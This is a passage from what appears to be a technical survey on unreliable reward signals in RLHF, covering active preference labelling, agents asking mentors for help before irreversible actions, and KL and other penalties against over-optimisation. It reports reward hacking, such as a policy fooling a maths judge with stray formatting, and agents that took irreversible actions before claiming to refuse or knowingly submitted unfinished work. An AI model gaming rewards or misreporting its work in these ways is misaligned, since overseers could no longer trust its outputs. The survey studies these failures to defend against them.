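| How the pipeline chose pairs | Average gain of the fine-tuned policy | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
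| Highest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted quality gap, by random draws from the predictions | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The difference between random and uncertain pairs was within the noise for the reward model, but not for the policy. The studies probably conflict because they used the labels differently, and a pair that is very useful for training a reward model can be a poor one for training the policy. Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so it learned best from pairs of one good answer and one bad one. Asghari and colleagues used the labels to fit a reward model, then trained the policy partly on the answers that model ranked highest and lowest.

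Asking about near-ties involves a similar trade-off. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label's information about the score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.105 for a gap of 2, so a near-tie reveals about 2.4 times as much about the gap. But misordering two nearly equal answers does little harm, and people may have no preference between them. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) combines a Swiss tournament, which pairs competitors with similar records, with an estimate of what each comparison would reveal. This beat random pairing when the budget was small.

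The pipeline can also buy labels during reinforcement learning. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) does this for tasks with checkable answers, buying labels only for selected samples. Every sample has a correct reward, but it is unknown until the pipeline pays for the label.

### Putting the answers back into the reward model

If the reward model is never trained on the answers, the pipeline has to request a new answer each time a similar case comes up. Xu and colleagues left their preference model unchanged and describe retraining it on the judge's verdicts as a natural extension.

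Retraining can fail if there are few new labels and many old errors. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts by having a language model label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. A label is suspect if the reward model disagrees with it. The pipeline automatically flips the labels with the strongest disagreement and sends the next most suspect ones to people. For the next round of training, it repeats each human label four times and leaves out many pairs of doubtful quality.

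With GPT-4o as the first labeller, human labels for 6% of a dataset of assistant conversations (roughly 9,700 of 161,000) raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. In a separate test with a weaker first labeller, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. When the pipeline added the same number of human labels without repeating them or removing doubtful pairs, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels, because the wrong labels still in the data outweighed the corrections.

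The labels in these experiments were unusually easy to learn from. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human preferences, reversed the 25% of labels that didn't match its predictions, and treated the result as the truth. Their simulated person therefore always gave the answer this reward model predicted. The labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* and *ActiveUltraFeedback* also came from AI models. The savings reported in all three studies could be much smaller with real annotators, who make mistakes and have different tastes.

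### When the answerer is no better

People disagree more on the cases that a judge is likely to decline. With a target of 90% agreement, Jung and colleagues found that on average 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on comparisons their judges declined, compared with 90.2% on those they decided. A single annotator would therefore give the minority's answer on nearly one declined case in five. If every case split that way and people answered independently, a vote of three would match the majority about 91% of the time but cost three times as much.

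A pipeline can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that select the comparison and the annotator together. This makes sense for the ibuprofen answer, since a pharmacist's label is more reliable than a layperson's. But if the annotators differ in taste rather than knowledge, the choice of annotator determines whose taste the policy learns, and saving labels is a poor reason to favor one person's taste over another's.

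Tiredness is harder to assess. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues blame heavy workloads for part of the noise in public preference data, but they did not measure the effect. Jain and colleagues saw raters improve between rounds, although each person worked for only an hour or two at a time. Flagged cases are harder than average, so labelling only these may tire people faster than ordinary labelling.

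The answerer may also share the reward model's mistake. Suppose DeepSeek-R1, like the eight reward models, prefers the ibuprofen answer because the patient was hoping for a yes. Its verdict replaces a gap of 1.2 with a gap of 2, and the answer's advantage rises from 1.2 to 1.47. The mistaken score is now larger, and the pipeline no longer treats it as doubtful. Training can make such cases more common, since a policy rewarded through the judge's verdicts can learn to write answers that the judge prefers even when they are wrong. People could catch some of these errors by rechecking a random sample of the judge's verdicts, if they can tell when an answer is wrong.

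## Asking for help while acting

A judge can score a training answer after the policy has written it, because the answer has not yet reached anyone. A system that deletes files, drives a car or advises patients has to ask for help before it acts. The system defers an action by stopping and letting a mentor, either a person or a trusted AI system, choose it.

The clinician in the ibuprofen example played a similar role, but that calculation covered one decision with known probabilities. A deployed system faces a long series of decisions, doesn't know the probabilities, and has to use the mentor's answers to learn when it can stop asking.

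### Learning when mistakes are permanent

Most guarantees in learning theory concern regret, the gap between the reward a learner received and the reward a good policy would have received. Typically, the guarantee is that average regret per step approaches zero over time. A learner can achieve this by trying everything, since early failures matter less to the average as later successes accumulate, but only if it can recover from every failure.

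*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't find out which is which without risking the bad one. Some definitions of regret don't reflect this loss, because they compare the learner with a good policy starting from the learner's current state. Once the learner is stuck with low reward, every policy would do equally badly from there, so the learner's regret stops growing.

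Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change what the learner maximises. At each step the system sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The objective is the product

payoff at step 1 · payoff at step 2 · … · payoff at step T

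which is the probability of getting through all T steps safely. If every action is 99.9% safe, the average payoff over 1,000 steps is 0.999, which looks nearly perfect, but the product is only 0.37.

Regret is now the mentor's product minus the system's. The system never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The aim is for both the total regret and the share of steps on which the system asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

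This would be hopeless if an answer about one situation gave no information about any other. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume local generalisation, which means that if the system is in situation x and takes the action the mentor chose in x′, its payoff differs from what the mentor would get in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

### Why asking rarely can fail

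Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that any algorithm that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps has worst-case regret approaching 1. This means that in some environments the mentor is perfectly safe but the system almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

The proof divides a line into many sections and gives each section its own safe action. At the edges of a section both actions are safe, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections on a line of length 1, two actions, L = 1 and 1,000 questions. The system can ask about at most 10% of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

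### Acting only near familiar cases

The mentor's policy in that proof has more and more unrelated switches as T grows. For their positive theorem, Plaut, Zhu and Russell rule this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. Formally, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary answers. Under this assumption, their algorithm's regret and query rate both approach zero.

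The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. To check for disagreement, it occasionally asks the mentor at random. At each step, it uses the weighted policies to choose a proposed action, then finds the nearest past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the algorithm takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

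Suppose a system that advises on ibuprofen describes each patient using only a kidney-function score from 0 to 100. A clinician has approved ibuprofen for a patient who scored 80 and refused it for a patient who scored 40. The distance threshold is 5 points.

| New patient's score | Proposed action | Nearest case with that action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | Approve | 80, 3 points away | Act |
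| 60 | Approve | 80, 20 points away | Ask |
| 42 | Approve | 80, 38 points away | Ask |
| 42 | Refuse | 40, 2 points away | Act |

The patient at 42 is close to a known case, but the clinician refused the tablets in that case, so it does not support approving them now.

If L is 0.001 per point, approving the tablets at 77 is at most 0.003 riskier than whatever the clinician would have done. No single error can add more than 0.005. The weighting of policies limits how many errors occur, and if there are 20, the total added risk is at most 0.1. A threshold of 1 point would reduce that limit to 0.02 but would require more questions.

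### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model evaluates the system and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues drop this restriction in 2025. The system's actions now determine which situations come next, the system has to earn reward as well as stay safe, and nobody resets it after a mistake. Regret compares the reward along the system's path with the reward along the path the mentor would have taken, so the reward lost by ending up in the low-reward state counts in full.

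They prove that average regret and the query rate still approach zero, using the same familiarity check. A system that is almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run will rarely drift onto a path the mentor would have avoided. Drifting loses at most one unit of reward per step, so total regret over T steps is at most about T times a quantity that shrinks to zero.

The guarantee needs a very large number of steps to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, over a million steps this is about 3% of steps when n = 1 and 53% when n = 10. When n = 10, reaching 3% would take 10^33 steps. Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest starting it with a set of existing examples so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space of situations.

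### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier proposed an agent that needs no measure of distance. It assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates them as it observes events. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until they cover more than a share β of the total probability, then picks the plan with the best worst case among them. For example:

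| World model | Probability | Value of bold plan | Value of cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 8% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 2% | 0.0 | 0.3 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only A and B and chooses the bold plan, whose worst case is 0.8. With β = 0.95, it must also consider C, so it chooses the cautious plan, whose worst case is 0.4.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent then draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. It asks for help if this amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. For example, if the agent's worst-case value is 0.4, the mentor would earn 0.7, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks with probability 0.15.

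Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. Unlike the familiarity algorithm, it learns from rewards as well as answers, so it can surpass the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent learns to favour the better one.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until such an event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. The agent cannot distinguish this model from the real world using observations made before the event. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays in the set that the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another plan, or asks for help if every plan has a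 worst-case value of zero.

The designers don't have to list the disasters they want to avoid, but the agent is just as reluctant to cause an unprecedented benefit. The probability that it ever causes a given event for the first time is at most (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of the corresponding zero-reward model. If that probability is 0.001, β has to be 0.99999 for the bound to be 1%. The set of models must include the true one, the calculations are intractable for any rich set, and the performance results hold only in the limit.

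### Whether the mentor is safe and available

The familiarity guarantees only ensure that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor, so they don't make it safe if the mentor will probably cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that if no safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

A mentor who acts safely can still be a poor supervisor. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have taken. This is a reason to have the mentor choose the action rather than approve the system's plan.

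In everyday use, the mentor is often the user, who may be wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. Blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time reduced this over-correction by about 72%.

The theorems also assume that the mentor always answers. An AI mentor is easier to keep available than a person. In *EqC* (2026), a persistent alarm suspends a robot's policy, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra finishes folding the garment. The agent's recovery then becomes a new training example. In *Next-Manip* (2026), Astra takes over when the robot's policy stalls and later hands control back, sometimes more than once in an episode. But the *EqC* agent had first practised on the real robot, which is harmless when folding clothes but would not be a solution for tasks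 where the first mistake is permanent.

If nobody answers, the system needs another plan, such as stopping. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) found that explicitly telling 12 language models when to quit a task raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

### What counts as a similar situation

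A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a mentor's answer about one would be a poor guide to the other. Plaut and colleagues argue that a good description of the situation would then place the two spots far apart. The system needs only the distance to its nearest past case, not the full description. This makes it easier, in principle, to satisfy the assumption that a mentor's answer applies to nearby cases, but the difficulty is then in finding the right distance measure, which the proofs assume is perfect.

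A distance measure doesn't help if the agent can't see the relevant difference. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched. The newest Claude and GPT models they tested never acted when the search listed both records or gave a count of two, but acted in 93% to 100% of runs when it returned only the first match with no warning.

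Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent can't ask selectively if it sees the same information whether there is one record or two. It must act without asking equally often in both cases, so it has to ask every time or accept the errors. A better lookup is a simpler fix. In a retail test with two customers who shared a name and postcode, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the search returned the wrong customer first. A lookup that also checked the street kept task completion close to its level with one customer, provided the user knew the street and told the truth.

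### Experiments on when to yield

An agent also has to ask for help in time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) used CoinRun, a video game whose training levels always placed the coin at the far right wall. On levels that changed this, an agent that asked when it was unsure of its next move did better than one that never asked, even when it asked very rarely. But it most often asked when it reached the wall, after it had already made its mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found a similar problem in language-model agents, which in some cases took an irreversible action and only then claimed to refuse.

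Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 simulated environments that ranged from grid mazes to robot arms. A novice agent had to make this decision at each step, on tasks that differed from its training tasks and with an expert it had not encountered before. To choose settings in advance, the researchers created a practice version of the problem on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real novice as the expert. Methods that used this practice version performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

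No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several. The familiarity rule got little support, since a detector of unfamiliar inputs did significantly worse than simple confidence scores in 10 environments. The detector is only a rough stand-in for the perfect distance measure in the theorems, but a developer would have to use something like it.

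A system may do better by also predicting whether help will be useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot's alert policy on simulated missions. The training included predictions of how much progress the robot would make alone and after a person intervened. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in 10-minute sessions while checking the objects it detected.

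| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by intervention and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rule raised an alert when the robot stopped moving or stopped reaching new areas. The learned policy interrupted people less often and gained more from each interruption, though over a third of its alerts still led to no useful intervention. A stuck robot can wait for help, so the study measures efficiency more than protection from permanent harm.

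Coding agents were much worse at asking for help in spring 2026. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed essential details from programming and database tasks and gave the agents a tool for requesting them. This tests asking for information rather than handing over control, but the agent still has to notice that it shouldn't proceed alone. On the database tasks, the best model solved 91% with full information and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. In 45% of one group of its failures, the model recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

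Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask about details missing from its tasks. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a missing detail, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward for the share of missing details it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. The reward required a complete list of the missing details, which the researchers had because they had removed those details themselves.

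## Tightening the KL penalty

When nobody can supply a better score, a developer can still limit how far a doubtful reward moves the policy. Raising β, the strength of the KL penalty, does this by penalizing every departure from the reference policy more heavily. The developer can raise β for the whole run or only for flagged samples. Stopping the run or rolling it back to an earlier checkpoint also limits the policy's movement, without changing β.

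### What a larger β does to a reward

The reward r affects the optimal policy only through the factor e^(r/β), so quadrupling β has the same effect on the optimum as dividing every reward by four. In the ibuprofen case, the mean reward of 1.2 multiplies the answer's odds relative to the pharmacist answer by 3.3 at β = 1, but by only 1.35 at β = 4.

Raising β shrinks the boost but can't turn it into a cut, because e^(r/β) is greater than 1 for any positive reward. The exact discount in the same case multiplied the odds by 0.63. At most, tightening makes the policy copy the reference policy, including its mistakes. Raising β also weakens the discount if a developer ties the two together through the formula λ = 1/(2β) from Hahami and colleagues.

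A larger β for the whole run also weakens the effect of rewards that were not flagged as unreliable. The table shows how an answer's odds change relative to an answer with a score of 0.

| β | Ibuprofen answer, disputed, mean 1.2 | Good answer, all ten models give +2 | Dangerous answer, all ten models give −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 3.3 | × 7.4 | × 0.14 |
| 4 | × 1.35 | × 1.65 | × 0.61 |
| 10 | × 1.13 | × 1.22 | × 0.82 |

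At β = 4 the policy has mostly stopped favouring the disputed answer, but it has also mostly stopped avoiding the dangerous one.

### Raising β for the whole run

Gao and colleagues tried a range of KL penalties on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, with a reward model of the same size. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point, whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty coefficient β just made the run settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping it early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They set β to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, but warned that their finding about the penalty might be sensitive to training settings.

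*ODIN* (2024) found a similar trade-off when policies learned to write longer answers for reward. A larger β kept answers from growing too long, but it also pulled the policy back towards its starting point and lowered its win score.

Newer results suggest that the penalty can do more than stop a run early. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on chat and school mathematics. The chat columns show how often a judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, and the mathematics columns show the share of problems solved. During training, either a small language model judge or a rule that checked the answer provided the mathematics reward.

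| Training | Chat, 1.5B | Chat, 3B | Maths with judge, 1.5B | Maths with rule, 0.5B | Maths with rule, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 26.3% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 21.7% | 44.2% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 59.2% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

They stopped every chat run early, based on its win rate on the training prompts. The KL penalty still raised the 3B model's win rate by more than eight points. If it were only a form of early stopping, it should have added little. This gain is the best evidence against Gao and colleagues' conclusion, although GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the chat preferences and judged the results.

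The mathematics columns show that the value of the KL penalty depends on the source of the reward. Without the penalty, the 1.5B policy learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags and ended up solving almost nothing. With the more reliable rule, the penalty made little difference at 1.5B and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. Some recent training recipes, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the penalty when a rule supplies the reward.

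The gradient penalty in the last row instead discourages steep training gradients, which steers the policy towards regions where small changes to it barely alter the reward. The idea is that mistaken high scores are often narrow spikes, with much lower scores for similar answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty wouldn't help where the reward model overrates a broad region of answers by a similar amount.

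They also tested resetting the reference policy to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory this only undoes the tightening. After one round, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). If that becomes the new reference, the best policy after the second round is proportional to π_ref · e^(2r/β), and i rounds are equivalent to training once with a penalty of β/i. Four rounds at β = 4 would therefore restore the ibuprofen answer's full 3.3-fold boost.

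On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy beat the reference summary 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty. At the same distance from the starting policy, its gold score was higher with resets than with any fixed β tested. Two other models also improved, by 8 and 16 points, and a fourth was unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the long training between resets, which let each round settle where the reward model was more accurate. The relationship between distance and gold score that Gao and colleagues found is therefore not fixed, but changing β alone may not be enough to improve it. If the policy is already hacking the reward model when a reset happens, the new reference policy will hack it too.

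### Stopping or rolling back

On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, stopping too early is safer than stopping too late. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score is d(a − b·log d), which peaks at some distance d*. Stopping at x times that distance gives

share of the peak gain = x(1 − log x)

A run that stops at half the best distance gets 85% of the maximum gain. A run that continues to twice the best distance keeps 61%, and one that continues to 2.7 times the best distance keeps none.

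A real run has no gold curve, so the developer has to pick the stopping point from some other signal. The proxy reward is a poor one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that holds the proxy reward near a threshold chosen by experiment. The proxy reward stayed near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing.

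The size of the training gradient may be more useful. In the run where the policy learned to fool the mathematics judge, Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient grow as the hacking began. But the gradient's size might not reveal a hack that earns steady reward over a broad range of answers.

The share of flagged answers is another possible signal. One flag on the ibuprofen answer is a poor reason to stop a run, because stopping also ends learning on every other prompt. But if the share rises from 2% to 10%, the policy as a whole is probably moving away from answers the reward model can score reliably.

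By the time a signal is clear, the policy may already have learned the wrong thing, and the developer then has to restore an earlier checkpoint. This removes everything the policy has learned since, including the good parts. It also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so if training resumes with the same reward and β, the policy will probably drift back to the same mistakes. The developer therefore also needs to relabel the flagged answers, close the loophole, raise β or make some other change.

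### Raising β only where the reward is doubtful

The KL-penalised objective is an average over prompts, so a developer can give each prompt its own β without changing the optimum for other prompts. With β = 4 on the ibuprofen prompt and β = 1 elsewhere, the disputed answer gets a 1.35-fold boost, while a well-supported answer to another prompt keeps its 7.4-fold boost.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to individual samples when training image generators. It scores each image with the training reward model and two others that take less compute. The uncertainty score is the share of the batch that the image beats under the training reward, minus its average share under the other two. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the others has a score of 0.55. The KL penalty applies only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest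 scores. Unlike the spread of an ensemble, this score is large only when the training reward looks too high.

In one task, He and colleagues rewarded readable text in the image, and in another, the correct number and arrangement of objects. To check for reward hacking, they measured general image quality with HPSv3, a reward model not used in training. The selective version in the table also resets its reference policy from time to time.

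| Method | Text score | Quality after text training | Object score | Quality after object training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on all images, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Penalty on uncertain images, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |

The selective penalty kept almost all of the trained skill and prevented about 60% to 65% of the loss in quality. Quality still ended below the starting model's, while a uniform penalty kept it slightly above. Adding a bonus for varied images raised quality to 9.75 and 9.27. The selective version also used resets and a different β, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing uncertain images.

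The nearest equivalent for language models is Banerjee and colleagues' method, which weights each answer's KL term by the variance of its reward. Most uncertainty methods, including Sun and colleagues', adjust the reward and keep β fixed. Apart from Banerjee and colleagues' method and the one above, both from 2025, there seem to be almost no published tests of a KL penalty that varies with reward uncertainty, so a developer who wants to use one with a chat assistant has almost no evidence to go on.

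### When a small KL hides a large error

All of these methods assume that a policy close to the reference policy can't exploit the reward much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this is false for some rewards. Kwa et al. write the measured reward as true quality plus an error, and consider how often the reference policy produces answers with extreme errors. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

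Suppose the reference policy gives an answer with reward t with probability t^(−a), where a is greater than 1, and that its average reward is zero. A new policy gives this answer with probability t^(−1/2) and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average reward rises by about

t^(−1/2) · t = t^(1/2)

which grows without limit as t increases. Moving a probability from q to p adds about p · log(p/q) to the KL divergence, so the KL cost is about

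t^(−1/2) · log(t^(−1/2) / t^(−a)) = (a − 1/2) · log t / t^(1/2)

A logarithm grows more slowly than any power, so this penalty falls to zero as t increases, while the policy's reward rises.

With an exponential tail, the reference probability is e^(−t), so the logarithm is about t and the KL cost is about t^(−1/2) · t = t^(1/2), the same as the gain. Any β above 1 makes the change unprofitable. With a normal distribution, the cost exceeds the gain at any β once t is large enough. The table uses a = 3 for the heavy tail.

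| Reward t | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1% | 100 | 0.22 | 99.9 |
| 10⁶ | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.034 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0045 | 10,000 |

Raising β doesn't solve the heavy-tailed case. Even at β = 1,000, the policy in the second row gains 1,000 and loses only 34 to the penalty. It answers exactly as the reference policy would 99.9% of the time, so its true quality is hardly any better. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people optimise for it. An alarm based on KL would miss this outcome, and their post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds that someone watching the policy's answers might not be able to tell it from the reference policy either.

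The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. An answer with a probability of 10⁻¹² will almost never come up in training, so the policy would have to reach it through gradual changes. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

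To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. The best example they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Rewards based on money, or on a physics simulator with exploitable bugs, are more likely to have heavy tails.

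Light tails don't rule out ordinary over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues observed with similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models were related to true quality, so that the answers with the most inflated scores also tended to be worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study such relationships by selecting cases with ever higher proxy scores, without a KL penalty. If quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error, quality keeps rising even when the two are correlated. But they also construct a case in which heavy-tailed errors are largest where quality is low. In one version, average quality is only about 0.0025 among cases with a proxy score above 20, compared with 1 across all cases.

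Two remedies work better than a larger β against heavy tails. One is to bound the reward, for instance between −1 and 1, so that a rare answer can't receive an enormous reward. *ODIN* found that the KL penalty made little difference once the pipeline clipped rewards. But clipping can create new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would have no reason to avoid very large losses. The other remedy is to cap the factor by which the policy can raise any answer's probability. With a cap of 10, the probability of the answer in the first row of the table could rise from 10⁻¹² to at most 10⁻¹¹, which would add only 0.0000001 to the average reward.

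### Alternatives to a uniform penalty

A KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which is only a rough guide to where the reward model is accurate. Dai and colleagues train the reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token in its own training data. They treat a policy's answer as unfamiliar if it contains a token that this prediction rules out. When they compared the policy's answers with the starting model's, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on which was better 75.9% of the time for familiar answers and 58.1% for unfamiliar ones.

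Their method gives unfamiliar tokens the lowest possible value during training and leaves other tokens unchanged. Unlike a larger β, this penalty can push an answer below its reference probability. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes. With each, the gold reward kept rising while most of the other methods over-optimised. It also kept rising at KL distances where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to get worse. But the method doesn't correct errors on familiar text. The ibuprofen answer uses ordinary words, so it would probably count as familiar and keep its full boost.

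An ordinary KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy ends up in each situation and what it does there. In the paper's simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the reference policy action by action, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

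They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the new policy's behaviour, which grows much faster when the policy does something the reference policy rarely does. Let r be the correlation between the measured and true rewards on the reference policy's behaviour. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

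With r = 0.8 and a measured gain of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 when χ² is 1. If χ² rises to 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

The bound also gives the penalty's coefficient on √χ², which should be the standard deviation of the measured reward times √(1 − r²). That is 0.6 standard deviations at r = 0.8 and 0.31 at r = 0.95. A developer could estimate r by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's answers. The resulting penalty reflects doubt about the reward model as a whole, but it doesn't use flags on individual answers.

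The χ² penalty also handles the heavy-tailed example better. In the first row of that table, √χ² is about 10,000 while the gain is only 100, so the change raises the penalized objective only if the coefficient is below 0.01. This protection holds for tails that fall faster than 1/t².

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments. The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher values are better.

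| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In glucose control, the KL penalty prevented disaster but did not improve on the reference policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible gain. For a chat assistant that gives a single answer, penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent, so only the switch to χ² matters, and its advantage is within the noise. Occupancy should matter more for agents that take many steps, but it is harder to measure because the developer has to train a second network to distinguish the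 two policies' behaviour.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) applies a KL penalty only to the policy's predictions over the prompt, leaving its answers unpenalized. A language model predicts the next token at every position, including while it reads the prompt, and penalizing changes in those predictions discourages training from changing how the model represents the task. On three tasks, hack rates stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy matched or improved on standard training.

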